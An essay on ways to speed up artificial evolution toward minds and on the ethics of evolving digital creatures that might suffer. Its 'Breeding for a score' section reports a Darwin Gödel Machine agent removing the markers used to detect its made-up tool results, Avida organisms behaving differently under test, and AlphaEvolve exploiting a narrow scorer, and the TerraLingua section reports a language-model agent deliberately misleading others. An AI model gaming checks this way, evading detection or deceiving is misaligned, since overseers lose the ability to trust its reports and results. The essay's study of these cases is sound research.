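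Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, measures a genome by the smallest number of "hub" genes needed for every interaction between genes to involve at least one hub. With 1,000 genes and five hubs, a population that takes random uphill steps will reach a peak within about 32 million steps on average. With 50 hubs, it takes at least 7.5×10^16 steps on some landscapes. A designer could therefore keep climbs short by choosing a genome with few hubs, although that might also exclude the kinds of brain that evolution would need to produce.

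A long climb isn't always bad for someone who wants to evolve a mind. Kaznatcheev points out that hard landscapes allow open-ended evolution even when the number of possible genomes is finite, because the population can keep improving without reaching a peak. The population doesn't need to reach a peak to produce a mind, since an organism can be intelligent long before it runs out of mutations that would improve it. But the improvements may be tiny, and fitness can rise for millions of generations without producing any new ability.

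## Which ways of speeding evolution up work, and where do they fail?

Designers have tried to reduce the number of generations a population needs by changing the tasks organisms face, the rule for choosing parents, what organisms can learn during their lives, and the source of new variants. Some gains are very large, but each method does badly on certain problems.

### Changing the tasks

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, found that changing a population's goal can make it evolve faster. One of their populations consisted of logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, w and z. The first goal was to output 1 if x differed from y and w differed from z. After 20 generations the goal switched to outputting 1 if either pair differed, and 20 generations later it switched back. Both goals involve comparing the same two pairs. The circuits evolved a separate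 part for each comparison, so they could adapt to a switch by rewiring only the part that combined the results.

Switching goals helped more when the goal was harder. The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the number of generations evolution needed with a fixed goal. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about five times as large (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so with switching it takes only about twice as long.

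*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In a simplified version, an organism multiplies two inputs by weights a and b and adds the results. The first goal is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, which requires a + b = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Large weights slightly reduce fitness, so a population with only this goal quickly finds a pair that works and then moves slowly towards the fittest one, a = b = ½. The second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both goals, and a population that alternates between them soon arrives there.

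Switching goals helps mainly when the goals are related. Kashtan and colleagues report that switching between goals with no shared sub-problems usually confuses the population and rarely speeds up its evolution. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) also found that changing environments helped some digital populations and hindered others. In the Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals*, Kashtan suggests that natural environments share sub-problems such as eating, not being eaten and reproducing. A designer could vary a digital world while preserving those needs, but nobody has a list of the sub-problems that make up general intelligence.

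The tasks can also evolve along with the organisms. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. It starts with one walker on flat ground and repeats three operations:

1. It creates new courses by mutating courses that their walkers can already handle, and keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
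2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces the resident if a visitor does better.

The researchers took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly, five times each. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 that counts as solving a course. With the same amount of training as POET had used, a planned series of gradually harder courses worked for many of the easier targets but fell well short of the hardest.

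Much of POET's success came from moving walkers between courses. Without these transfers, it solved none of the hardest courses. In one case, a walker learned to shuffle in a crouch on flat ground. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved this upright walker back to flat ground, it went on to score 349, while the crouching one reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

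POET is evidence that the best preparation for a hard task may be a different task that nobody would think to assign. But its courses vary only in stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, so a longer run would produce only better walkers. It also isn't guaranteed to reach any particular target. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says that the original still had trouble balancing creativity against optimisation.

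### Ignoring the goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search chooses parents for how differently they behave, without regard to the goal. An organism's score is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier organisms.

They tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. A robot that drove into one of these dead ends finished nearer to the exit than one that had started along the correct, roundabout route, so selection for closeness to the exit favoured the wrong robots. That approach solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search succeeded in 39. Once robots had visited the dead ends, ending up there again was no longer rewarded, so selection favoured robots that reached new places.

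Novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, a robot could always end up somewhere new by driving into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 2. A world rich enough for minds would offer far more ways to be new but useless than an open field does. Novelty search works well when the obvious measure of progress is misleading, but it needs some other limit on what counts as new.

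### Learning within a lifetime

Evolution can also go faster if organisms learn, even though their offspring don't inherit what they learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this with an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 possible wirings, about a million, gave any advantage. A wiring with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so without learning, selection couldn't favor any organism until chance produced the complete solution.

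Hinton and Nowlan gave each gene three forms. A 1 fixed the connection correctly, a 0 fixed it wrongly, and a ? left it to learning. An organism tried random settings for its ? connections, up to 1,000 times, and stopped if it found the right wiring. Finding it sooner meant more offspring. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds on trial g as 1 + 19(1 − g/1,000). An organism born with the right wiring has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. The formula gives these averages:

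| Genes left to learning, with the rest correct | Chance of finding the right wiring | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Born with it | 20 |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| Any number, but with one gene wrong | 0 | 1 |

Learning can speed up evolution by giving organisms an advantage for being genetically close to a solution, even when only the complete solution improves fitness. At the start of the simulation, half of all genes were ? (left to learning), a quarter were 1 (correct) and a quarter were 0 (wrong), so about 3 of the 1,000 organisms had no wrong genes. These had 13 question marks on average and only a modest chance of learning the correct wiring, but that was enough for selection to begin. The population soon consisted of organisms that could learn the wiring, which evolution never found without learning.

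In the Baldwin effect, learned behaviour gradually becomes inborn. Fontanari and Santos object that the 1987 simulation showed only that selection favours learning, since many question marks remained at the end. They ran the model until every organism had the same genes. The fully inborn solution took over in 16.7% of runs with learning, after about 2,000 generations on average, but in only about one run in 10 million without it.

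That improvement of more than a million times can overstate how much learning saves. A thousand organisms with 1,000 trials each can perform up to a million trials in a generation, about the number of possible wirings. Testing wirings at random would take a similar number of tests, on average, to find the right one. Learning therefore saves a great deal if a trial uses far less energy or time than producing a new organism, as Hinton and Nowlan assume. It saves much less in a simulation where running the brain takes most of the computation.

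More learning isn't always better either. In the table, an organism with five question marks does almost as well as one with none, so selection to fix the last few genes is weak. Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning and slow with none or too much. The organism must also be able to recognise the right wiring when it finds it, as Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote, and in nature that ability has to evolve first.

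### Letting a language model propose the mutations

Most random changes to a program break it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, instead uses changes suggested by a language model. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The language model reads some of the best programs so far from a database and proposes edits. The evaluator scores the results, and the highest-scoring programs go into the database.

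AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood since 1969, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The saving compounds when the method is applied to larger grids by splitting them into smaller ones. A 1,024×1,024 grid requires five rounds of splitting, so the new method uses about 10% fewer multiplications (48^5 instead of 49^5). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports that a similar system has since found improved bounds on how many 1s a grid can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

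*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programs that write programs. It started with a coding agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and edit files. The agent rewrote this software but left the language model unchanged, and each working version joined an archive from which later versions could branch. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on a standard test of software repair rose from 20% to 50%.

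Designers have gradually handed over more of the process:

- **Choosing parents:** The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges an agent partly by its whole branch of descendants. This is sensible given the Avida replays, in which some crucial mutations brought no immediate benefit.
- **Deciding what to improve:** *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed, handmade procedure for suggesting improvements, which suited coding and little else. Hyperagents can rewrite that procedure too.
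- **Running the search:** In *AgentDiscover* (2026), published in October, the agent runs the whole search, builds its own tools and performs experiments before submitting an answer.

Even AgentDiscover needs a separate program to score its answers, and writing a good one can be most of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

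Using a language model to edit the evolving code is probably the most powerful way now available to speed up evolution on problems with an automatic test. The speed comes largely from what the model learned from human writing, so using one to edit a burrower's brain would end the burrower's isolation from human data. What the model learned about how injured animals behave could enter through the code, even if the burrower never encountered human text.

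### Searching among whole worlds

A designer who doesn't know which world would lead to minds can apply selection to the worlds themselves. Automated Search for Artificial Life, or ASAL, uses AI models that connect images with text to search for promising settings in existing systems, such as simulated flocks and cellular automata. Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Many Worlds* that ASAL looks for good starting configurations, whereas in their method the inhabitants keep learning while selection acts on the worlds.

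Their worlds are Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata, in which several small neural networks act as rival species on a grid. Each species competes to change the cells around it, and its share of a cell depends on how well its "attack" matches up against the others' "defence". The networks continually adjust to occupy more of the grid. Without intervention, these worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or fill with a single species.

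Berdica and colleagues ran up to 30 worlds at once and gave each two scores for how much it differed from other worlds. The first compared the rise and fall of its species with that of species in an archive of earlier worlds. The second used an image-recognition model to measure how different the world looked from the others running at the time. The researchers replaced the lowest-scoring worlds with altered copies of high-scoring ones. The surviving worlds developed shapes that moved while keeping their boundaries, ant-like trails, and clusters that sent out small groups of cells to colonise distant areas.

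This is an improvement on worlds that freeze, but the scores reward variety and appearance, and nobody tested whether the inhabitants could solve problems. The risk of selecting for appearance is clearer in *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Users type a phrase, such as "A green eye", and evolution adjusts a swarm of particles until pictures of the swarm match the phrase, as scored by an AI model. This can produce something that looks like an eye without requiring it to see.

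### Evolving molecules

Directed evolution applies artificial selection to real molecules, usually proteins. Researchers make many mutated copies of a gene, test the proteins that cells build from them, and use the best as parents for the next round. In 1993 the chemist Frances Arnold adapted an enzyme that normally works in water to a solvent that nearly disables it. After three rounds, a version with ten mutations was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original.

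Testing by hand limits directed evolution to a few rounds a month. Phage-assisted continuous evolution, which Kevin Esvelt, Jacob Carlson and David Liu introduced in 2011, automates the test. The evolving gene sits inside a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers remove a gene that the virus needs to produce infectious offspring and put it in the bacteria, where it switches on only if the evolving protein does the desired job. Fresh bacteria flow constantly through the vessel, so viruses that reproduce too slowly wash out. In one experiment, the system completed about 200 rounds in eight days.

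That experiment evolved an enzyme to start reading DNA at a signal it had previously ignored. The researchers selected for this in two stages, first for recognising a hybrid of the old and new signals, then for recognising the new one alone.

Evolving real matter avoids the question of whether a simulation can be conscious, but these methods are far from evolving organisms. Only one protein changes, while the virus, the bacteria and the machinery of the cell all come from nature. These methods are also slower than digital evolution. At 25 rounds a day, a billion rounds would take about 110,000 years.

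### What the designers already knew

Each of these methods depends on the designer knowing something about the target, or the route to it, before the run begins.

| Method | What the designer supplied |
|---|---|
| Varying goals | Goals that share sub-problems |
| POET | The ways in which courses can vary, and the scores that mark a useful challenge |
| Novelty search | A measure of which differences in behaviour matter |
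| Learning within a lifetime | A signal that tells the organism when it has succeeded |
| Language models | Human knowledge of programming, and an automatic test of the answer |
| Search among worlds | Statistics and image models that stand in for "interesting" |
| Phage-assisted evolution | A link between the desired activity and reproduction |

The graded rewards in Avida fit the same pattern, which the no-free-lunch theorem from computer science helps to explain. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible fitness function, provided they never test the same candidate twice.

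Suppose there are only three genomes, A, B and C, in a row, and each is either good or bad. That allows eight possible landscapes. One method tests A and then its neighbour B, while another tests A and then jumps to C. The table shows how often each method finds a good genome in two tests.

| Landscapes | A, then B | A, then C |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 6 | 6 |
| The six in which quality changes at most once along the row | 4 | 5 |
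| The two in which it changes at every step | 2 | 1 |

Jumping away from a bad genome is the better method when neighbouring genomes tend to have similar fitness, and the worse one when they tend to differ. Over all eight landscapes, the advantages cancel exactly. A method can beat another only where its assumptions match the problem, so no method will speed up evolution in every world.

The theorem allows evolution to succeed without anyone supplying the knowledge, although it is sometimes taken to rule this out. Its average covers every conceivable fitness function, and the vast majority of these are pure noise, in which similar organisms do no more similarly than unrelated ones. In physical environments, similar organisms usually do similarly well without anyone arranging it. For example, a slightly sharper eye is usually slightly more useful.

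A population can also gain information about its environment during the run. *Facilitated Variation* reports that when organisms evolved under changing but related goals, their genomes carried information about past goals, so a small mutation could produce a large and useful change. This prepared them for new goals, but only ones that resembled the old. The theorem also assumes a fixed fitness function, whereas among self-replicators each organism's success depends on what the others do.

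So a designer doesn't need to understand minds before evolving one. But the large, reliable speed-ups have come on problems whose structure someone understood, and a designer can't expect similar speed-ups in evolving a mind without comparable knowledge of how minds work. Natural evolution proves that a world can supply the necessary structure itself, though it took hundreds of millions of years after the first nervous systems to produce humans.

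### Breeding for a score

Without an agreed measure of consciousness, a designer could select only for something that seems to accompany it. But selection favours whatever raises the score, and populations have often raised it in ways their designers didn't intend. In one mild example, walkers trained directly on courses that POET had generated learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because falling lost them 100 points.

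*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers who run such experiments, contains many others. Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve ways of walking. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. In another experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which mushrooms were edible. Edible and poisonous mushrooms were presented alternately, and the networks evolved to follow that pattern without learning to tell the two kinds apart.

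The story most relevant to testing for consciousness comes from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. He wanted to prevent his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so the system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing during the test in response to them. When Ofria made the inputs random, organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed the test by luck.

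These organisms did not know they were being tested. A mutation that happened to slow them down in one situation spread because its carriers left more descendants.

Language models make such loopholes more likely in one respect, because they can propose elaborate changes in a single step. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that worked for every whole number but scored it only on perfect squares. It found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares but often not for other numbers. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one agent was scored on how rarely it made up its tools' results, and it removed the markers that the developers used to detect made-up results.

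Three substitutes for consciousness seem especially tempting, and each has its own loopholes.

**Integrated information.** A designer could score organisms by Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. Even if the theory is right, this would score the simulated brain, while consciousness would depend on the Φ of the physical computer. High Φ also doesn't require intelligence, so selection might fill the world with large grids of simple elements that do nothing. Calculating Φ exactly is infeasible for all but very small brains, because a system of n elements has 2^n − 2 one-way divisions to check. That is 254 for an animat with eight elements but about 2×10^90 for a worm with 300 neurons. A designer would have to use an approximation, and selection would favour brains whose Φ it overestimated.

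**Tests of learning.** Selecting for unlimited associative learning would at least produce organisms that can do something difficult. But any test presents particular stimuli in a particular order, and organisms might evolve to exploit those details, as in the mushroom experiment. A population might pass by evolving a separate trick for each of the five features, even though the test is supposed to work because those features occur together in animals.

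If organisms reproduce when they convince an observer that they are suffering, they will evolve to be convincing. They could do this by evolving experiences, but any signal that convinces the observer would work just as well. Signs of pain in an isolated population would then be much weaker evidence that its members feel pain.

Selecting organisms that pass a test can produce the ability the test was meant to detect, or a trick for passing without it. Whichever is easier to evolve will probably appear first, and that is often the trick. Suppose mutations that produce a trick are 100 times as common as mutations that produce the ability. There is then about a 99% chance that the first organism to pass uses a trick, and its descendants will probably take over the population. Making the test harder helps only if it rules out a larger share of the tricks than of the genuine solutions.

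A safer plan is to keep the tests for consciousness out of the selection process. The designer would select for survival in a world with scarce food, changing dangers and a penalty for every element of the brain, and would test the organisms only afterwards. Organisms can't evolve to pass a test that never affects their reproduction. This protection disappears if the designer runs a thousand worlds, tests them all and continues only those that score well, because that is also selection. The plan also removes only one source of error, since a test is still no more reliable than the theory of consciousness behind it.

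### Steering and surprise

Steering therefore makes a run faster by narrowing what it can produce. A population with a fixed target stops when it reaches it, even if the target was the wrong one. Without a target, a population can go on producing new things, but most of them will be irrelevant to minds. POET and the search among worlds are in between, since they reward new challenges or new behaviour, but only of kinds that their designers chose to measure.

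The right amount of steering depends on the experiment's purpose. Researchers who only want to produce a conscious organism should use all available knowledge, while those testing whether evolution would produce one unaided should use as little as possible, because each piece of help reduces how much of the result evolution produced on its own.

Worlds inhabited by language models are the clearest case of helping evolution too much. In *TerraLingua* (2026), 20 agents begin on a grid with scattered food. They can move, give or steal energy, reproduce, talk to their neighbours and leave written notes that outlast them. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. Offspring inherit numerical scores for personality traits such as openness and dominance, with random changes.

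The results look much like a society. Agents drew up energy-sharing plans, which later agents revised and extended. Agents also wrote one group of notes giving commands and another declaring independence from them. One agent left a note saying that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others. In the main version, populations lasted about 1,670 steps on average, or at least 16 lifetimes.

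Steering also caused problems here. When the instructions encouraged agents to be creative, each wrote nearly twice as many notes as in the main version, but they neglected to gather food and reproduce, and their populations died out after about 108 steps on average.

The researchers kept their measurements separate from selection. Another language model studied the records afterwards, and the agents had no access to its judgements, so they couldn't adapt to them. But this separation can't remove traits the agents started with. Every agent makes its decisions using the same language model, which was trained on human writing. One agent introduced itself in fluent English at the first step, before any selection had taken place. The agents' general helpfulness probably also comes from training, since companies train such models to be cooperative.

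In TerraLingua, mutations alter the agents' personality scores and agents rewrite the notes, but the language model never changes. It could already use language, plan and deceive at the start, so these abilities could not have evolved during the experiment. Researchers could replace the language model with small, untrained networks that mutate from one generation to the next. The first agents would then have no language, and it might take an extremely long run for any to evolve it.

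## What would such an evolution cost the organisms in it?

An extremely long run would also contain an enormous number of organisms, and some might have feelings long before any could talk. If Ginsburg and Jablonka are right about open-ended learning, conscious animals appeared on Earth more than 500 million years before humans did. In a digital run with the same order of events, most of the organisms would be feeling creatures that lived and died before an intelligent one evolved. Their welfare would matter whether or not the run succeeded.

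Suppose a world holds a million burrowers at a time, each burrower lives for 30 simulated days, and an intelligent one appears after 10 million generations. That makes 10 trillion burrowers. If they start to feel a tenth of the way through, 9 trillion of them can feel. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) puts the number of people who have ever lived at over 108 billion, so the burrowers that feel would outnumber them by about 80 to one. If each of those burrowers starves on its last day, together they spend about 25 billion simulated years starving.

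Feelings may come in degrees, which would reduce the total. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) describes a utilitarian rule that gives a creature half the weight of a human if it can feel half as much pleasure or suffering. If a burrower can feel a thousandth as much as a person, the burrowers' starvation is equivalent to 25 million years of a person starving. But the total also includes the lives in every failed run.

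Nobody knows how many of these organisms would suffer, or how much. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks how we should judge the magnitude of AI suffering, how we should count the systems at risk of it, and whether destroying such a system is morally comparable to killing an animal.

### What goes wrong in "Crystal Nights"

*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a short story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan, follows a developer who tries to evolve a conscious, human-level intelligence. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, owns an extraordinarily fast processor and uses it to run a world of crab-like creatures called Phites. The AI researcher he most wants to hire, Julie Dehghani, refuses the job because evolution works through "failure and death". Daniel promises to be as kind as possible. He then makes a series of choices, each of which seems reasonable to him:

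| Choice | Daniel's reason | Effect on the Phites |
|---|---|---|
| He erases ten million Phites and keeps a few thousand promising ones | He has no room for every branch of the family tree | Millions of lives end, without pain |
| He blights their main food crops | Survival should depend on planning and communication | Whole groups starve |
| He decides against making starvation quicker | Long hunger gives them more time to find a solution | Dying takes longer |
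| He replaces each dead group with mutated cousins | The world would otherwise soon be empty | Hundreds of millions of tribes starve |
| He ends death only when they start to talk about grief | He considers their earlier suffering shallow | Every earlier generation goes unprotected |
| He ends births | Immortal Phites would fill the computer | Couples keep trying to make children and fail, and some Phites kill themselves |

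The painless erasures are the hardest of these to judge, because they harm the Phites only if losing a future is bad for them. The decision to keep starvation slow is the easiest, since Daniel knows how to reduce the suffering and keeps it because it may speed up the result.

His test for when to start caring is also badly chosen. He detects grief through the Phites' conversations, so he can't detect it until they have language. A creature that can't describe hunger may still feel it, as newborn babies presumably do.

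Daniel keeps insisting that he has no choice. One of the Phites, Primo, eventually learns what he did and points out that he could have waited for a better machine, or left the task to his grandchildren. Daniel's choices are forced only because he wants to finish within his own lifetime and ahead of his rivals.

The story is fiction, so it can't show that famine would produce language, but Egan does hold the moral view behind it. In *The Dust Theory*, he says his biggest regret about his earlier novel *Permutation City* is that it treated the evolution of intelligent life in a simulation uncritically. He now thinks that anyone who actually did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt". Our ancestors suffered in the same way, but he thinks this gives us no right to inflict such suffering on others.

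### The case for restraint

Metzinger proposes a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial conscious experience ("synthetic phenomenology") or knowingly risks creating it. The moratorium would cover an attempt to evolve conscious life.

Metzinger starts from the principle that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Biological evolution has already caused one "explosion" of suffering by producing nervous systems in vast numbers of animals. A second explosion, in machines, could be as large or larger, and might be impossible to reverse. We can't calculate the risk because we have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and Metzinger considers it unethical to run incalculable risks of this size. He also wants funding for research to reduce our ignorance, and would shorten, extend or refine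 the ban depending on the results. He admits that this research might itself create the first artificial suffering.

Much of the worry is about the possible scale of the suffering. *Digital Minds* notes that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might experience many lifetimes in a few hours. It quotes Saad and Bradley's warning that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the suffering in the history of life on Earth.

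Witkowski and Schwitzgebel add a reason that doesn't depend on numbers. They argue that people who create artificial life may owe it more than a stranger would, much as parents have special duties to their children, because they put these beings in a vulnerable and dependent position without their consent. If so, a designer can't excuse a famine among them on the grounds that famines are common in nature.

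They also recommend that designers avoid creating AI systems whose claim to human-like moral consideration is unclear. An engineer might do this by building only systems that clearly have such a claim or clearly lack one. Evolution makes this much harder, because a lineage that changes gradually from a bare self-replicator into something like a person will almost certainly pass through the unclear cases, and may spend millions of generations there.

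### Three replies

One reply is that the creatures may feel nothing. If integrated information theory is correct, or if Anil Seth is right that conscious beings have to be alive, then an ordinary computer can simulate any number of famines without hurting anyone. But someone who is 99% sure of this still has to take the other 1% seriously, and 1% of the 25 million human years of starvation in the earlier illustration is 250,000 years. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (Dung, 2023) supports basing such decisions partly on expected value, as this calculation does, and partly on deliberation. Deliberation seems necessary because the probability and the weight are both guesses, and the answer changes in proportion to each.

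*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as he formulates it. Even if that is right, a flaw in his argument doesn't show that the creatures are less likely to suffer. We would need a positive reason to think that programs can't suffer.

Another reply is that good lives may outweigh bad ones. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, but many people would reject that assumption. Without it, the answer depends on how many creatures die young. *Prevalence of loss-of-function alleles does not correlate with lifetime fecundity* explains that a population can stay stable only if early deaths keep pace with births. An elephant can have about ten young in a lifetime, while some animals have millions.

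Suppose an adult's life is worth +100 on some scale of welfare and the life of a creature that dies young is worth −1. If a couple has ten offspring and two survive to adulthood, the offspring add 200 − 8 = 192 to total welfare. If the couple has 1,000 offspring and two survive, they add 200 − 998 = −798. A designer of artificial evolution could escape Haldane's speed limit by giving each parent a thousand offspring, but if the young can feel, doing so could turn a world that is good on balance into a very bad one.

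A positive total wouldn't settle the matter either. Parents who give a child a good life overall would still be wrong to starve the child for a month. Daniel hopes to avoid the problem by breeding Phites that are happy and grateful to him. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried that people will be tempted to build minds as capable as ours and design them to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Such minds might not suffer, but their contentment would be poor evidence that their creators were treating them well.

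The last reply is that a ban would stop useful research on systems that almost certainly feel nothing, such as eight-digit strings or circuits that distinguish two tones. But Egan explicitly accepts genetic algorithms that produce specialised programs for simple tasks. Metzinger's wording would also allow them, because researchers who use them neither aim to create consciousness nor knowingly risk doing so.

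The difficult cases are worlds like Geb and JaxLife, whose creatures have neural networks and whose builders want evolution to go as far as possible. The current creatures are so simple that a ban would prevent very little expected suffering, and it would stop the experiments that could show whether complexity keeps growing. A more sensible rule would be to cap brain size, examine what evolves below the cap, and raise it only after outside reviewers agree. The cap is only a rough safeguard, because nobody knows how small a brain can be and still feel.

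### Does selection need suffering?

Selection requires some organisms to leave more offspring than others, but the others don't have to be hurt or die early. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2023), in *Substitution load revisited*, point out that having fewer offspring is mathematically equivalent to losing more of them. The "deaths" in Haldane's cost of selection can therefore be offspring that never existed.

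Suppose 100 good foragers and 100 poor ones reproduce in two different worlds:

| | Good foragers | Poor foragers |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh world: offspring born | 200 | 200 |
| Harsh world: offspring that survive | 120 | 80 |
| Gentle world: offspring born, all of which survive | 120 | 80 |

Selection is equally strong in both worlds, but 200 young die in the harsh one and none in the gentle one. *Population Genetics Meets Ecology*, a guide to simulating populations, shows more generally that, with suitable settings, a rare gene variant that raises fertility spreads as fast as one that raises survival.

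Human populations offer a real example of selection through family size. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied the genes and family sizes of 409,629 people in Britain. Those with genetic scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children, so selection worked against traits that most people value. This selection may be weak. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that genes account for only about 15% of the variation in fertility, and says that early deaths were a significant factor in human selection until recently. A designer can make selection through fertility much stronger by setting each organism's number of copies according to its performance.

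In a gentle digital world, every organism could get enough energy to live out a fixed lifespan in safety. Good foraging would earn extra energy that affected only how many copies the organism left, and each element of its brain would use up some of that extra energy. Selection would then favor a larger brain only if it brought in more energy than it used, as in a world with scarce food, but no organism would starve. The system would create only as many offspring as it had room for.

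The Phites' distress when births stop shows that the losers may also suffer from being childless, if they have evolved to want children. The designer could avoid this by having the system copy genomes after their owners' lives end, so that reproduction never depends on mating or a wish for offspring. But the world would then have no courtship or parental care, which may be among the things that make minds more complex.

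The system also doesn't have to erase anyone. *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009) observes that the organisation of digital organisms is much easier to preserve than that of biological ones. If each of the 9 trillion feeling burrowers had a worm-sized brain that took 7,500 bytes to record, a large data centre could store them all in about 68 petabytes. A stored burrower feels nothing, so storage only makes it possible to run it again. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel mention the idea that software life may be less valuable because people can copy it, but they find it troubling.

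### Pain as a way to learn

Removing famine and early death does not guarantee a world without pain, because pain may evolve as a way of controlling behaviour. Metzinger thinks suffering was efficient because it forces animals to learn. If burrowers that hate damage avoid it better and so leave more copies, selection will favour hating it even where damage is never fatal. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that something else could do the same job without felt suffering.

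Differences in pleasure might be enough to guide behavior without pain. A creature that gets 5 points for food and −5 for an injury has the same reason to choose food as one that gets 10 and 0. But nobody knows whether a zero in a program corresponds to a neutral feeling, so adding five to every score might not make the creature feel any better.

Metzinger suggests a more direct approach. He argues that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

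- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences states as its own.
- Some of those states are negative, and it wants them to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real, and can't recognise them as representations that its own brain has produced.

Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. For example, a creature might register damage and respond to it while experiencing the signal as mere information. Metzinger offers the list as a first attempt, and some of it is open to doubt, since a simple animal may not need a model of itself to be in pain.

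The larger problem is that a safeguard in the genome can evolve away. Metzinger cites Agarwal and Edelman's point that a brain which recognises its states as representations has to do more computation, and he thinks this is why such brains have rarely evolved. A mutation that removed the safeguard would therefore make a burrower more efficient, and its descendants would spread. The designer would have to build the safeguard into the fixed rules of the world, where mutation could not change it, and check that no burrowers had evolved to bypass it.

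### Does speeding evolution up make it crueller?

Stronger selection can reduce the number of lives a run needs. In the earlier example of Haldane's cost, 1.8 billion lives are lived while a useful gene variant spreads. Making selection ten times as strong cuts that number to 180 million, but about the same number of organisms die for lack of the variant. The biologist Darlington, however, compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that strong, quick selection reduces these deaths too.

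So if the typical life is bad, the faster route involves less suffering, unless it makes each life more than ten times worse. Whether it does depends on how the designer strengthens selection. The designer could make more copies of the best foragers without hurting any creature, but blighting the crops would hurt all of them, including those that go on to reproduce. If the typical life is good, the faster route means fewer good lives, although few people think we have a duty to create as many creatures as possible.

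Other shortcuts differ just as much:

- **Saving progress** helps a great deal, because restarting from saved copies spares all the lives it would take to repeat the earlier steps.
- **Starting with ready-made nervous systems** saves computation but may spare hardly anyone, because it skips the stages at which organisms are least likely to feel.
- **Learning within a lifetime** can guide evolution, but it may do so through pain. Metzinger warns that artificial suffering could become commercially attractive if it made AI systems learn faster.
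- **Faster hardware** leaves the number of lives in a run unchanged and gives people less time to intervene. Daniel's team lets the Phites' world race ahead whenever it doesn't need human attention, so whole populations can starve between one progress report and the next. A designer could instead have the program pause whenever brains reach a set size, and restart it only after someone has examined them.
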